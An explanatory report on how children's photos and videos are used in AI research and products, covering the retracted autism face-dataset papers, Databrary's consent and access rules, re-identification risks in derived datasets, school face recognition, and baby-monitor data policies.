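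In 2019, a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, started the photograph collection by downloading children's pictures from websites about autism. According to The Transmitter's news report *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, he assembled more than 2,900 photographs and labelled half of the children autistic and half not. The comparison pictures came from across the internet. He published the collection on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing machine-learning data. Unlike the video dataset, it contained the pictures themselves, so a parent could not remove a photograph from the collection by deleting it from the original website.

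In May 2022, Piosenka wrote on Kaggle that the site had removed the collection for violating its terms of service. He later put the files on Google Drive and posted the link. Other people uploaded copies to Kaggle, and some added more faces. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, a blog post by Smut Clyde criticising research built on dubious data, describes one copy that had grown to 3,374 images.

In autumn 2025, staff at the publisher Springer Nature were about to investigate one article when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, alerted them to another. It contained "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can be a sign of machine-written text. Both articles used Piosenka's photographs. The publisher then searched everything it had published and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, and to remove the text of all but one, leaving only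 the retraction note and details such as the title and authors.

The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. After its reporter contacted Google and Piosenka, the other users' copies disappeared from Kaggle, as did Piosenka's comments with the link to Google Drive.

### How many papers publishers have retracted

*Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (Medical Brief, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Springer Nature had completed nearly all of the 38 retractions. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, warning readers but leaving the articles in place. Dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no notice.

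The publisher MDPI later retracted more studies under the heading *RETRACTED* (2026). It withdrew work by Alam, Rashid and colleagues in August, and work by Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini and by Akter, Ali and colleagues in October. The table lists these with the other known cases.

| Publisher | Retractions | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | 38 | A few still unfinished in March 2026 |
| MDPI | 3 | August and October 2026 |
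| Wiley | 3 | Two in 2023, one in August 2026 |
| PLOS | 2 | December 2025 |
| Frontiers | 2 | May 2026 |
| Elsevier | 1 | March 2026; another paper has an expression of concern |
| IEEE | None reported | Expressions of concern on 25 articles |

The total is 49, if Springer Nature has finished. It could be slightly too high, because most notices describe the dataset without naming it. Elsevier's removal notice to Bidwe, Mishra and colleagues (2026), for example, concerns a paper on eye gaze that may have used other pictures. The total could also be too low, because publishers don't announce retractions in one place.

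Wiley's two retractions in 2023 came from an unrelated investigation. One may be *Retracted* (2023), a notice from Hindawi, a Wiley company, about another paper on autism and faces. The notice lists possible signs of manipulated publishing, such as rigged peer review, but does not mention the children's consent. A publisher could therefore retract such a paper without noticing the problem with its pictures.

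The main reasons given in the later notices are that nobody had verified the diagnoses and nobody could show that the parents had consented. PLOS One first republished one paper without the children's faces, on 16 December 2025, then removed the whole article a week later (*Retraction*, 2025).

Many of the researchers objected. In the journal's other *Retraction* (2025), which concerns software for detecting autistic children's emotions, they replied that they had used Kaggle data in good faith and followed what they considered standard practice in computer science. The researchers named in Wiley's *Retraction* (2026) and the *Retraction* (2026) in Frontiers in Psychology also disagreed with the retractions, but those named in the *Retraction* (2026) in Frontiers in Robotics and AI accepted the decision.

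Their appeal to standard practice is believable, because reviewers accepted at least 90 publications that cited the dataset. Tim Kersjes, who leads research integrity at Springer Nature, suggested to reporters that computer scientists may be less alert to privacy than psychiatrists or paediatricians. He also said that editors and peer reviewers should have caught the problem, since the publisher's automatic checks screen for other problems, such as plagiarism.

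### The argument that the images were public

Long before the retractions, a Kaggle user raised the same concerns about privacy and consent. Piosenka answered that he had broken no privacy restrictions because all the images were public. He then asked what could be more ethical than helping children with autism get an early diagnosis and treatment.

His defence has some merit, because some families post pictures so that strangers will see them, and late diagnosis does harm. A parent who puts the word "autism" in a video's title has already disclosed something about the child's health, so a researcher who finds the video through that word hasn't uncovered a secret.

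The main reply came from Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, who told The Transmitter that posting an image online does not necessarily mean consenting to its use in research. Nissenbaum's theory helps explain why. A parent who posts on an autism website is usually speaking to other families. When a collector copies the photograph without the accompanying story, crops it to the face and gives it to software developers, both the audience and the purpose change, and the child has not agreed to either use.

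Early detection would be a stronger justification if there were no other way to pursue it, but researchers can ask families first, as consent-based research archives do. The public-availability argument is stronger for the videos than for the photographs of faces, for two reasons that apply only to the videos. The parents had chosen to show the behaviour that the researchers labelled, and deleting a video at least stops new downloads.

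### How a label publishes a diagnosis

An ordinary photograph of a six-year-old may contain no health information. Once somebody files it in a folder marked "autistic", everyone who downloads the collection also receives a claim about that child's health. The claim can hurt the child whether or not it is true, just as a wrong result from a classifier can.

Leaving out the names offers limited protection. Someone with a named photograph of a child, such as an insurer or a school, could search the collection for the same face in seconds. At the stricter threshold in the school study by Singh and colleagues, a search would return only about 0.3 false matches on average from 2,900 other faces, and would find a child who was in the collection about 82% of the time. The success rate for these photographs would probably be lower because they vary so much in angle and lighting.

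### Why unverified labels ruin the science

Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, downloaded the dataset and was "completely horrified". She pointed out that nobody can confirm whether any of the children is autistic without knowing who they are. A picture on an autism website could show a sibling or a model, and some of the comparison children could be autistic.

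If a fifth of the labels in each half were wrong, a program that recognised autism perfectly would agree with only 80% of the labels. A program that agreed with 95% would have to be detecting something else that separated the two halves, such as a style of photograph common on autism websites. Because nobody knows how many labels are wrong, it is unclear what a high score on this dataset means.

A baby's face and brain develop at around the same time in the womb, so some scientists have asked whether facial differences might reflect differences in brain development. Alvares considers this a valid line of research, but it needs carefully controlled photographs, parental consent and confirmed diagnoses. She and Bishop both say that facial features cannot be used to diagnose autism.

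In *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, Mohammadi, Rezaei‐Hachesu and colleagues (2026) report a rare test on children from outside the training dataset. They trained two networks on 2,536 faces from what appears to be a copy of Piosenka's collection, then tested them on 19 children in Iran, nine of them autistic. One network classified 8 children correctly and the other 13. Guessing by coin toss would get 13 or more right about one time in twelve.

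After further training on local children, the networks classified 13 and 17 of the 19 correctly. However, the researchers had filmed the autistic children in an autism clinic and the others in a kindergarten, so the extra training may have taught the software to tell the two places apart.

### Why retraction does not remove the copies

A retraction warns readers about a paper, and removing the text also takes down any children's faces printed in it. Akter and colleagues' paper was removed for this reason, "to protect the identities of those included in the dataset". But a journal can't delete the photographs from Google Drive, other sites or the computers of people who downloaded them. It also can't withdraw software trained on them, though there are regulators and courts that can order a company to delete a model.

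New papers have continued to appear. In June 2026, *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health* used a "publicly available" set of 2,936 faces of children with and without autism. The paper by Mohammadi and colleagues came out in a Wiley journal that October, less than two months after Wiley had retracted an article over the same kind of data. Mohammadi and colleagues had obtained written consent from the parents of the Iranian children and refused to share those pictures because the children could be identified from them, but they did not apply the same standard to the 2,536 faces from Kaggle.

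### Children in LAION-5B

General image datasets contain identifiable children too. LAION-5B, which developers have used to train image generators, is a list of links to 5.85 billion images and their captions. In *Brazil: Children's Personal Photos Misused to Power AI Tools* (2024), Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in the dataset. Its companion report on Australia the same year found 190 of Australian children. Each count came from a review of less than 0.0001% of the dataset. Some captions or web addresses included the child's name, and others revealed where and when the picture was taken.

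LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, confirmed that it contained the Brazilian photographs and promised to remove them. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal pictures off the internet. Families could act on that advice only if they knew the dataset existed, and by then a developer might already have downloaded the pictures.

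## Research archives: consent, restricted access and withdrawal

Some archives share recordings of children only with the families' permission and limit who can watch them. One example is Databrary, a video library at New York University founded by the psychologists Karen Adolph and Rick Gilmore. It opened to researchers in 2014 and shares unaltered video, including faces and voices. Other research groups keep their video private and publish only the data that software extracts from it. Both approaches keep the original video from the general public, but neither lets a family take back what others have already downloaded.

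### Who can watch

Only researchers eligible to lead independent studies can apply for access to Databrary, and their institution must sign a contract. Under Databrary's *Appendix A — Formal Access Agreement* (2020), the institution confirms that its ethics board meets US standards and that its researchers have had ethics training. It accepts responsibility for what they do with the recordings, and agrees to use the recordings only for non-commercial research or teaching and to report any suspected breach of confidentiality. The researchers promise not to try to re-identify or contact anyone in the videos. More than 780 institutions have signed, according to Databrary's *Ethical Data Sharing*.

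An approved researcher can give access to staff and students, including undergraduates. The researcher sets an expiry date for each person's access and is responsible for their conduct. A researcher who changes jobs loses access to other people's restricted recordings until the new employer signs.

A single signed agreement gives researchers access to every dataset shared on Databrary. Many data agreements cover only one dataset and a stated project, but Databrary chose a general agreement to make reuse easier. It also lets researchers use the data for browsing, teaching and preliminary analysis without approval from an ethics board, unless their own institution requires it. A parent who agrees to share a recording therefore can't know which studies will use it.

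### What a family can agree to

Researchers have to label every file with one of five levels.

| Level | Who can see the recording |
|---|---|
| Unknown (permission missing) | People whom the original researcher selects |
| Private (the default) | People whom the original researcher selects |
| Authorized Users | All approved researchers, and any students and staff to whom they give access |
| Learning Audiences | The same people, who may also show clips in talks and classes |
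| Public | Anyone |

Databrary's standard form for families, *Appendix B — Data Sharing Release* (2020), has two yes-or-no questions: whether approved researchers may use the recording, and whether they may show excerpts to others. A family can agree to the first and refuse the second. The form does not offer the Public level, but excerpts can still reach the public if somebody films a talk where they are shown and posts it on YouTube. Databrary warns families of this risk and tells them that viewers may hear names or see parts of the home.

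Databrary recommends asking for permission to share a recording at the end of the session, when the family knows what the camera has recorded. This permission is separate from consent to the study, so a family can refuse without losing its place in the study or any payment. Everyone in the recording has to agree to sharing. If the invented father's clip were going to Databrary, the researcher would also need permission for the brother playing in the background.

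For children who are old enough to decide for themselves, the researcher follows a script, explaining that only the people who work in the room can see the recording so far and asking whether scientists elsewhere may see it too. The researcher also tells the child that friends, teachers and classmates won't be able to watch it unless the child says so, that the child can refuse even if the parents agree, and that nobody will be upset by a refusal. The child must give a definite yes, and a parent must also sign. For younger children, the parent decides alone.

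The script makes it easy for the child to refuse, but it leaves out some of what the parents read, including that the library will keep the recording indefinitely, that nobody can retrieve copies already shared, and that an excerpt could end up on the internet. A twelve-year-old would probably understand these points, though a six-year-old might not.

### The case for unaltered video

*Sharing identifiable video* (Gilmore, 2023), written by Databrary's co-founder, argues against disguising recordings because doing so takes time and money, makes the video less useful to other researchers, and may create a new risk if a commercial company does the work. Gilmore instead proposes leaving the video unaltered and sharing it, with the participants' permission, only with trained, supervised researchers.

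The experiments on blurring and skeleton data partly support him. Blurring a baby's face hid signs that assessors needed, and an attacker who knew the method could often identify people from disguised skeleton data. Researchers can also use unaltered video to answer questions that nobody had in mind when it was recorded. For example, they could use a recording of toddlers learning to walk to study how parents talk to them, but only if the soundtrack is intact.

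An archive can combine disguise with restricted access. It could give a blurred copy to someone studying how children walk, and the original to someone studying facial expression. This would cost more to run than giving every approved user the full recording, but it would fit data minimisation better. If a copy leaked, blurring would still partly disguise the children in it, which access rules cannot do.

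### Insiders and breaches

Approved Databrary users can download recordings, whose safety then depends on the user's honesty and the security of their institution's computers. Databrary can cut off a user who breaks the rules, but this doesn't bring back a recording that has already leaked. The institution generally has to pay for any damage the violation causes, which gives it a good reason to supervise its staff.

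The number of institutions matters too. If each has the same independent chance *p* of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* institutions is:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sharing recordings with more institutions creates more places from which they can leak. If the chance of a leak at each institution, *p*, were 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1% with 10 institutions and about 54% with 780. The real value of *p* is unknown, and many institutions may never download anything. A leak at one institution would also expose only the files that its own researchers had saved.

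Some insiders may already know the family, because a university that films local children may employ their neighbours or their friends' parents. Such a person could come across the child while looking for something else, and would still know what they had seen even though the rules forbid them to use it.

Databrary's founders also want to make large-scale analysis easier. In a grant proposal, Databrary lists "scriptable access" among its aims, which would let a program fetch data without a person selecting each file. This would help researchers repeat one another's work, but it could also help a dishonest user copy many recordings quickly. *Appendix H — Terms and Conditions of Use* (2020) allows Databrary to investigate excessive downloading that threatens the site's operation.

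### Permanent storage and limited withdrawal

Some ethics boards encourage researchers to promise to destroy recordings after a fixed time. Databrary asks researchers to remove such promises from new consent forms, because it intends to keep everything indefinitely. It notes that the two main US funders of this research, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, do not require destruction. In its model plan for grant applications, Databrary states that "Files, once uploaded, are never deleted", and that users see only the latest version. But the access agreement provides for removing data, so a family should ask whether removal means erasing the file or only hiding it.

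Permanently stored data has not always remained accessible. When Databrary launched a new version of its website, it explained that some data had been offline for a long time.

Families can withdraw permission only for future sharing. Databrary tells them in its form that "information previously shared cannot be retrieved". If a father withdrew permission after three laboratories had downloaded a clip, a fourth could no longer get it, but the first three might still have their copies.

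A father who wants to withdraw his daughter's recording from Databrary would have to contact the researcher who made it, because Databrary does not usually store the names of the people in its files. This is good for privacy but makes withdrawal depend on one person's records. If the researcher has died or retired, the institution can appoint someone to look after the data. If it appoints no one, Databrary's staff take over, but they will not change who can see a dataset without written instructions from the institution. If the researcher has destroyed the list that links names to files, the father may be unable to show which recording is his daughter's.

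### Children who grow up

According to Databrary, US federal policies do not require researchers to ask for consent again when a child reaches adulthood if doing so is impractical or increases the risk to participants. Asking again can increase the risk because researchers would have to keep names linked to recordings for many years, and a thief or careless employee could expose them.

This is a real problem, but it doesn't justify leaving the grown child without a choice. An archive could print a random code on the family's copy of the form and store the same code with the recording. Anyone holding the form could then ask the archive to remove the recording without giving their name. Families would lose some of the forms, and the archive could not recover copies already downloaded, but some people would have a choice that they don't have now.

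A child who was six when Databrary opened in 2014 turned eighteen around 2026. Databrary also accepts recordings made before it opened, so some of the children in them may have been adults for years.

### Permission given before current AI

Some ethics boards have decided that the wording of older consent forms already allows sharing through Databrary. An institution may also let researchers store old recordings without permission if the families are hard to reach and the risk is low. But a board that judged the risk in 2015 could not have tested the software available in 2026. A video of a baby reaching for a toy may have seemed to reveal little private information then, but software may now be able to estimate the baby's risk of autism from it.

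Even under the newer form, families agree that the library may hold "information supplied by researchers who analyze data from this session", which could include a health estimate that a program produces years later. The ban on re-identification would not prevent this, because a researcher can estimate whether a child is autistic without identifying the child. An ethics board might object, but the family would not necessarily hear about the study.

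The sections on permitted use in Databrary's terms, as revised in February 2021, do not mention AI. Its general rules still settle some cases:

| Use of a child's recording | What the general rules imply |
|---|---|
| Training a commercial product | Forbidden, because use must be non-commercial |
| Uploading it to a company's AI service | Probably forbidden without written permission, because users may not transmit content to other websites |
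| Training a research model on the university's own computers | Apparently allowed, with any ethics approval the institution requires |
| Training a model to identify the children | Forbidden |

Users who create "new data products" from Databrary's content agree to share them through Databrary or a similar repository. If a trained model or a set of embeddings counts as a data product, this rule would push researchers to distribute it. A family that later withdrew its video would then also have to worry about those products.

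The Qualitative Data Repository, an archive at Syracuse University that holds materials such as interviews, has a policy called *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLMs)*. It bans uploading any of the archive's data to online AI services that may keep or reuse it. Researchers may upload ordinary data, but not restricted data, to services that promise by contract not to keep or reuse it. They may use restricted data with a model that runs on their own computer or in a secure institutional system without a network connection, if they describe the set-up when they apply for access. The policy grew partly out of discussions with ICPSR, a large social science archive with similar rules.

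A children's video archive could adopt the same three categories, but enforcing them would be hard. The Qualitative Data Repository says it relies mainly on researchers' good faith because it can't easily see what they upload. The researchers in the NEST study described earlier kept one private collection away from commercial models.

University rules can also conflict with an archive's. Northwestern University's *Incorporating AI into Your Research Responsibly* allows certain cloud models that run within the university's protected environment, but a researcher who follows that guidance could still break Databrary's ban on sending content to other websites. Northwestern's *Responsible Use of AI in Human Research* (2024) advises researchers not to assume that people have consented to the use of their data in AI tools. Under that advice, researchers using Databrary could not treat a general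 agreement to "research" as permission for every kind of model.

### Sharing only derived data

Two datasets from 2026 are distributed without video. ASD-FEAT comes from the infant play sessions described earlier. For *MindTS-MMD*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 children with Tourette syndrome, aged 6 to 12, at hospitals in China. The children retold stories, acted out roles and answered questions designed to bring out states such as calm, shyness and irritability.

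| | ASD-FEAT | MindTS-MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 318 infants and toddlers, 54 of them autistic | 60 children, all with Tourette syndrome |
| What users get | Face and eye landmarks, gaze, embeddings and spectrograms, plus age, sex and diagnosis | 43 numbers summarising each response, a transcript, and notes on emotions and tics |
| What the researchers withhold | Video, sound, names, birth dates and exact ages | Video, sound and names, and each child's age, sex, medication and tic severity |
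| Who can get it | Anyone who accepts the licence | Researchers who apply and sign an agreement |
| Reported re-identification attack | None | None |

Both research groups obtained written consent from parents or guardians, and Wang and colleagues also obtained the children's assent. Their consent process separated the hospital's internal use of the recordings from the release of derived data. This gave families a clearer choice than a single agreement to "research" would have, because they could see that the video itself would stay with the research team.

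Liaqat and colleagues are not quite consistent about the remaining risk. They write that "some residual risk may remain" and acknowledge elsewhere that privacy risks persist, but they also write that re-identification is, to their knowledge, infeasible with current techniques. They base this confidence on how little detail the data contains. For example, they chose a tool that marks 68 points on the face partly because newer tools with hundreds or thousands of points might make identification easier. These precautions are sensible, but the disguise experiments showed how misleading a privacy claim can be when nobody has tried to break the protection.

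Wang and colleagues are more cautious about what they release. They withheld each child's clinical details to reduce the risk of indirect identification, and they removed names, schools and places from the transcripts. They do not estimate the remaining risk.

The two groups also differ in how they control access. ASD-FEAT's licence forbids re-identification and commercial use, but the researchers do not require a signed agreement. These terms would be difficult to enforce against someone who downloaded the files without giving a real name. Applicants for MindTS-MMD must give their name, institution and position, and agree not to link the data with other datasets.

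Withdrawing a child from Liaqat and colleagues' dataset is no easier than from Databrary. They plan to keep every version available so that other scientists can repeat earlier results. Unless they made an exception, the data of a child withdrawn from the next version would remain in the previous one.

Derived data also limits what later researchers can do, which supports Gilmore's argument. Researchers who develop a better way to track a baby's eyes cannot apply it to ASD-FEAT without the hospital's video. Wang and colleagues accept that their summaries may lose fine details of facial movement, particularly during tics.

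### Recognising a child without rebuilding the video

ASD-FEAT links each child's sessions under one code and shows at which of six ages the child attended. The 318 children are spread across 63 possible combinations of ages (2⁶ − 1), or 126 combinations of ages and sex. Some combinations will be much more common than others, but a relative who remembers which appointments a child attended could narrow the list to a few children, perhaps to one, and then read the diagnosis beside the code.

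Anyone who identifies a child in MindTS-MMD also learns the child's diagnosis, because every child in the dataset has Tourette syndrome. The dataset contains about 167 responses per child, with notes on whether a tic occurred and, where observers could tell, which part of the body moved. A teacher might recognise a child from an unusual combination of tics, especially alongside what the child said. Even if a school's name is removed, people who know the school could still recognise a story about something that happened there.

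The transcripts are also among the most useful parts of the dataset, so removing them to protect privacy would make it much less useful. Software that used only the words picked the right one of seven emotional states 73.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for software that used only the visual measurements. The difference is uncertain because the test group had six children.

### Rebuilding sound and pictures

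An attacker may also try to turn derived data back into something a person can recognise. How well this works depends on how much detail the data keeps, which differs greatly between the two datasets.

Liaqat and colleagues describe their spectrograms as "reduced-resolution". They measured the sound's energy in 112 frequency bands 200 times a second, which gives 22,400 numbers per second, compared with 48,000 in the original recording. A 25-second stretch of speech would take 560,000 numbers as a spectrogram but only 18 in MindTS-MMD.

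A spectrogram leaves out the exact timing of the sound waves. Software can estimate the missing timing well enough to produce audible speech, and many speech synthesisers do this as their last step. Librosa, the free software that the researchers used to make the spectrograms, includes a function that converts them back into sound. The result may sound metallic, but a listener could probably still make out words. If an adult said the child's name during play, the name might be audible in the reconstructed sound.

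An attacker might not need to rebuild the sound, because voice-recognition software often works from spectrograms. A parent was the child's play partner in 1,358 of the 1,886 sessions. Adult voices are much easier to match than young children's, so the parent's voice may be the weakest point in the dataset's privacy. Nobody has reported testing this on ASD-FEAT, and background noise or the age of the recordings could make matching harder.

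Rebuilding pictures from the embeddings is more difficult. One method starts with a random picture or clip, passes it through the network that made the embedding, and adjusts it until the two embeddings agree. If *f* is the network, *e* the published embedding and *x* the attacker's guess, the attacker looks for the *x* that makes this total as small as possible:

‖f(x) − e‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how far the guess's embedding is from the published one. *R* penalises pictures that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Another method is to run many ordinary videos through the same network and train a second network to turn the embeddings back into pictures. Researchers have used such methods to recover recognisable images from image-recognition networks and faces from face-recognition embeddings.

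Those successes do not carry over directly to ASD-FEAT. Its embeddings come from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions rather than to tell faces apart. I3D reduces 16 frames, about half a second of video, to 1,024 numbers for colour and 1,024 for motion. A rebuilt clip might show a child in a high chair reaching for something, but the face would probably be too vague to recognise.

Liaqat and colleagues go further and argue that these embeddings describe movement "rather than visual content". That is doubtful for the colour half. The network calculates it from ordinary colour frames, and it may retain traces of clothing or the room. I3D is also free to download, so anyone can produce matching embeddings from their own videos. Someone with a named copy of one session, such as a former clinic employee, could run it through I3D and look for the same numbers in the dataset. A match would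 reveal the child's code, which links to all the child's other sessions and the diagnosis.

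## Cameras in use: schools, nurseries and homes

Some schools use face recognition to take attendance, charge pupils for lunch or control who comes through the gate. Others have tried software meant to detect whether pupils are attentive or upset. In homes, AI baby monitors record how infants sleep, move and breathe. The operators of these systems usually already know the child's name, so the main hazards are surveillance, reuse of the data for other purposes, data theft and automated inferences about the child.

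### How many schools use face recognition

Nobody keeps an official worldwide record of facial recognition in schools. The campaign group Privacy International published a map in November 2026 to help fill this gap, and introduces it in *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*. The map lists named schools, suppliers, incidents and regulators' decisions that the group collected over several years of tracking school technology. Readers can submit more cases through an online form.

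The group's main examples are too different to add together. In the Indian state of Karnataka, a planned attendance system is expected to cover more than 52,000 schools. Reports from China put the technology in nearly 1,000 schools, and reports from Russia put it in more than 60 institutions. In Serbia, investigators searched purchasing records and found school cameras capable of face recognition, which doesn't prove that anyone has switched it on. The group also mentions a Texas school district with face recognition at 32 entrances. Privacy International's *Facial recognition*, an older case list, dates that example to October 2019, so it is not evidence of recent growth.

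An earlier University of Michigan project, *Cameras in the Classroom* (2021), had similar trouble. No single report covered the rules in each country, so two people searched Google separately with many different terms.

These methods can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. A country with active journalists and open purchasing records will seem to have more cameras than a secretive one, and a lack of reported cases may only mean that nobody has looked. Privacy International also campaigns for stronger protections and asks for examples that support its case. Even when a school is known to use such a system, outsiders usually can't find out how often it makes mistakes, how long it keeps the pictures or whether staff have used them for anything else.

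### Lunch, attendance and entrances

*Reprimand* (2024), a decision by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concerns Chelmer Valley High School in Essex. The school had taken canteen payments by fingerprint since 2016, and in March 2023 it switched to face recognition for its roughly 1,200 pupils, aged 11 to 18. Parents received a letter with a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part, according to The Independent's *School reprimanded after using facial recognition technology to take canteen payments*.

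Until November 2023, the school treated families who did not return the slip as having agreed. The ICO rejected this because valid consent requires a positive action. It also noted that most pupils were old enough to decide for themselves, so asking only their parents had taken that choice away from them. The school had not consulted parents or pupils, asked its data protection officer for advice, or assessed the risks in advance.

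The formal reprimand covered only the missing risk assessment, and the school paid no fine. By then it had asked pupils for explicit consent, which the regulator welcomed. The decision therefore does not forbid schools from using face recognition at lunch, but the regulator recommended that the school consider more carefully whether the system was necessary and whether it might discriminate.

A Swedish case from 2019 had a tougher outcome, although the system was much smaller. An upper secondary school in Skellefteå had used cameras for about three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The families had consented, but the Swedish data protection authority decided that their consent was not freely given, because pupils depend on their school. It also found that teachers could take attendance in less intrusive ways. It fined the local school board 200,000 kronor (about €19,000).

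Scottish schools had faced the same objections. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition in schools* describes a 2021 pilot in nine North Ayrshire schools, with the supplier that Chelmer Valley later used. After privacy campaigners complained, at least two schools chose fingerprints instead. The regulator later told the council that the nine schools had probably broken the law. Fingerprints are also biometric data, but a child has to touch a reader, whereas a camera can recognise a child who hasn't noticed it.

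The University of Michigan's *Facial Recognition in Schools* lists attendance and security among schools' main practical reasons for buying these systems, and notes that sellers and users usually describe the technology as more efficient and accurate than other ways of checking identity. It also spares children from carrying a lunch card, which they might forget. These benefits have to be measured against the best alternative, though, and Chelmer Valley already had a cashless system.

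Security is a stronger reason for using cameras than shortening queues, because the harm it aims to prevent is much worse. Privacy International records that the Texas City school district spent $6.3 million in eight months on protection against school shootings, including $621,000 on an identification system to detect people barred from the grounds. In another case it lists, administrators had built a database of sex offenders, people under restraining orders and former employees.

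A face-recognition system with a watchlist can stop a listed person at the door, but it can't recognise a dangerous person who is not on the list, and an attacker who is a current pupil may well not be on it. To find the few listed adults, the cameras also have to scan every child who walks past. A school could limit the intrusion by immediately deleting every face that does not match the list, but without published retention rules, parents can't check whether it does.

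Recognition errors matter more when children need the scan to get something essential. The planned Karnataka system connects to a database that verifies who receives free midday meals, and Privacy International concludes that a child's lunch will become conditional on a face scan. The best system in the study of school photographs described earlier failed to match 1.5% of pairs showing the same child up to two years apart. At that rate, about three children in a school of 200 would fail the scan each day. They could miss a meal if teachers were unable to overrule the software.

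### Pressure to agree

Consent is only a safeguard if families can refuse. Privacy International's *Consent in Schools* explains why refusing is hard at school. Education is compulsory in most countries, so a parent who keeps a child at home to avoid a camera may face prosecution. Most families have few schools to choose from, and those nearby may belong to the same authority and use the same technology. Teaching a child at home takes money, time and skill. Under European data protection law, consent is also doubtful when there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority, and public authorities run many schools.

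The strength of this argument depends on what happens to a child who refuses. At a canteen till, the school could let any child pay by card, in the same queue and at the same price. Consent would then be fairly meaningful, as long as staff didn't press for it. But a camera that films a whole classroom cannot leave out one child, and a school that moved the child to another room would be punishing them for refusing.

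Privacy International warns that teachers may also feel pressure to accept cameras in their classrooms because they fear losing their jobs. That would leave fewer people to object on a child's behalf. In November 2024, the United Nations' independent expert on the right to education recommended that governments ban face recognition in schools and universities altogether, which would make individual consent irrelevant.

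### Judging attention and emotion

Software that estimates a pupil's emotions is harder to check than software that identifies the pupil, because nobody else can easily tell what the pupil feels. Schools have used one such system, 4 Little Trees, from the Hong Kong company Find Solution AI. During online lessons, it tracked points on a pupil's face through the computer's camera and labelled the expression with an emotion such as happiness, sadness, anger, surprise or fear. It also recorded marks and how long the pupil took to answer questions. Teachers received reports on each pupil's motivation, strengths and weaknesses. In early 2021 the company said that 83 schools in Hong Kong used the product and that it identified emotions correctly about 85% of the time.

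That percentage means little unless we know what counted as correct. If people labelled pictures of faces by how the faces looked, a high score would show only that the software agreed with them about appearances, not that it could tell what the pupils felt.

People's facial expressions often don't match their feelings. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. They found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, which is more often than chance but far too rarely for scowling to be a reliable sign of anger. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating or having a stomach ache.

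An invented example shows what this could mean in a classroom. Suppose a pupil is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 30% of it. Suppose the pupil also scowls during 10% of the remaining time, mostly while thinking. Of all the scowling, the share that reflects anger is:

(0.05 × 0.30) ÷ [(0.05 × 0.30) + (0.95 × 0.10)] = 0.015 ÷ 0.110 ≈ 14%

Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would still be wrong about six times out of seven. The error comes from assuming that a scowl means anger, so better cameras would not fix it. Voice, posture and context might improve the estimate, and a teacher who knows the pupil already has most of that information.

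Attention scores are particularly likely to misjudge children with neurodevelopmental conditions. Some autistic children listen better when they look away from the speaker, and a child with ADHD may fidget while listening closely, so a score could mark both as disengaged. A low score could also be a sign of the condition, so a school that bought the system only to track engagement could end up holding inferred health data.

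Such a score could also be stored alongside other information about the child. According to Privacy International's *From Playground to Database*, the software that English state schools use to manage records brings together pupils' home addresses, health information and safeguarding reports, and some of these products now include AI features. The national pupil database, which includes special needs status, has kept named records indefinitely since 2002. The report gives no indication that emotion scores enter these records, but a school that stored them in the same software would not need to re-identify anybody.

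The European Union has banned most emotion recognition in education. Elsewhere, a school can often still buy it.

### What a baby monitor keeps

Parents choose baby monitors themselves, and many find them useful. These cameras are somewhat easier to study than those in schools because companies publish their terms of sale. Cradlewise makes a crib that has a built-in camera and bounces gently to soothe the baby. According to a company help page, the crib can collect the baby's sounds, eye movements, body movements and breathing rate.

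Under Cradlewise's *Terms and Conditions* (2025), the company may use data from its crib to train its AI unless parents switch off "Allow Data Uploads". While this setting is on, the crib uploads short silent video clips when something happens, along with images of the inside of the crib, depth measurements and spectrograms for detecting cries. Parents who opt out still get software updates, but not ones tailored to their baby.

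Cradlewise tells customers that the camera cannot see outside the crib, that the crib records sound only with permission, and that software removes everything except the baby's sounds before upload. If that filter failed, the company could recover part of a conversation in the nursery, even from a spectrogram.

How much history Cradlewise shows parents depends on what they pay. The basic service shows one day of sleep information, the middle plan 14 days and the top plan the full history. The top plan also includes a week of snapshots, taken once a minute. A baby who spent 12 hours a day in the crib would appear in 720 pictures a day, or 5,040 a week. Parents can see only the last seven days of the 30-second clips that come with alerts.

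These limits cover what parents can view and don't commit the company to deleting anything. The terms refer parents to a separate privacy policy for storage. A parent on the basic plan who sees only yesterday's sleep therefore can't assume that the company has erased last month's.

Other companies make similar claims on their customers' data. Owlet's *Privacy Policy* (2026) applies to sensors that measure a baby's heart rate and oxygen level, and CuboAi's *Privacy Policy* applies to a camera that warns parents when a baby's face is covered. Nanit's *Privacy Policy* (2022) applies to a crib camera, and the company has since made more specific promises in *Our privacy policy*.

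| Company | Data about the baby | Use beyond the service itself | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cradlewise | Video clips, images, sounds, movement, breathing | Training AI, unless parents opt out | Set by a separate policy |
| Nanit | Crib video, breathing motion, development | Improving products and developing new ones (2022) | For as long as parents choose, and not after the account closes (later page) |
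| Owlet | Heart rate, oxygen, sleep, movement | Research and training AI, where the law allows | As long as it needs the data for its services, its other stated purposes or legal duties |
| CuboAi | Voice recordings, photographs, movement | Improving its products | Not stated in the passage on data use |

CuboAi asks parents who refuse to provide movement data not to use its products. This choice is clearer than a hidden setting, but a family that refuses after buying the camera would no longer be able to use it.

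On its newer page, Nanit reassures customers about deletion and says it never sells their information. But its 2022 policy allowed it to transfer the data to a buyer if the business was sold, so a company that a family had never chosen could end up holding videos of their child.

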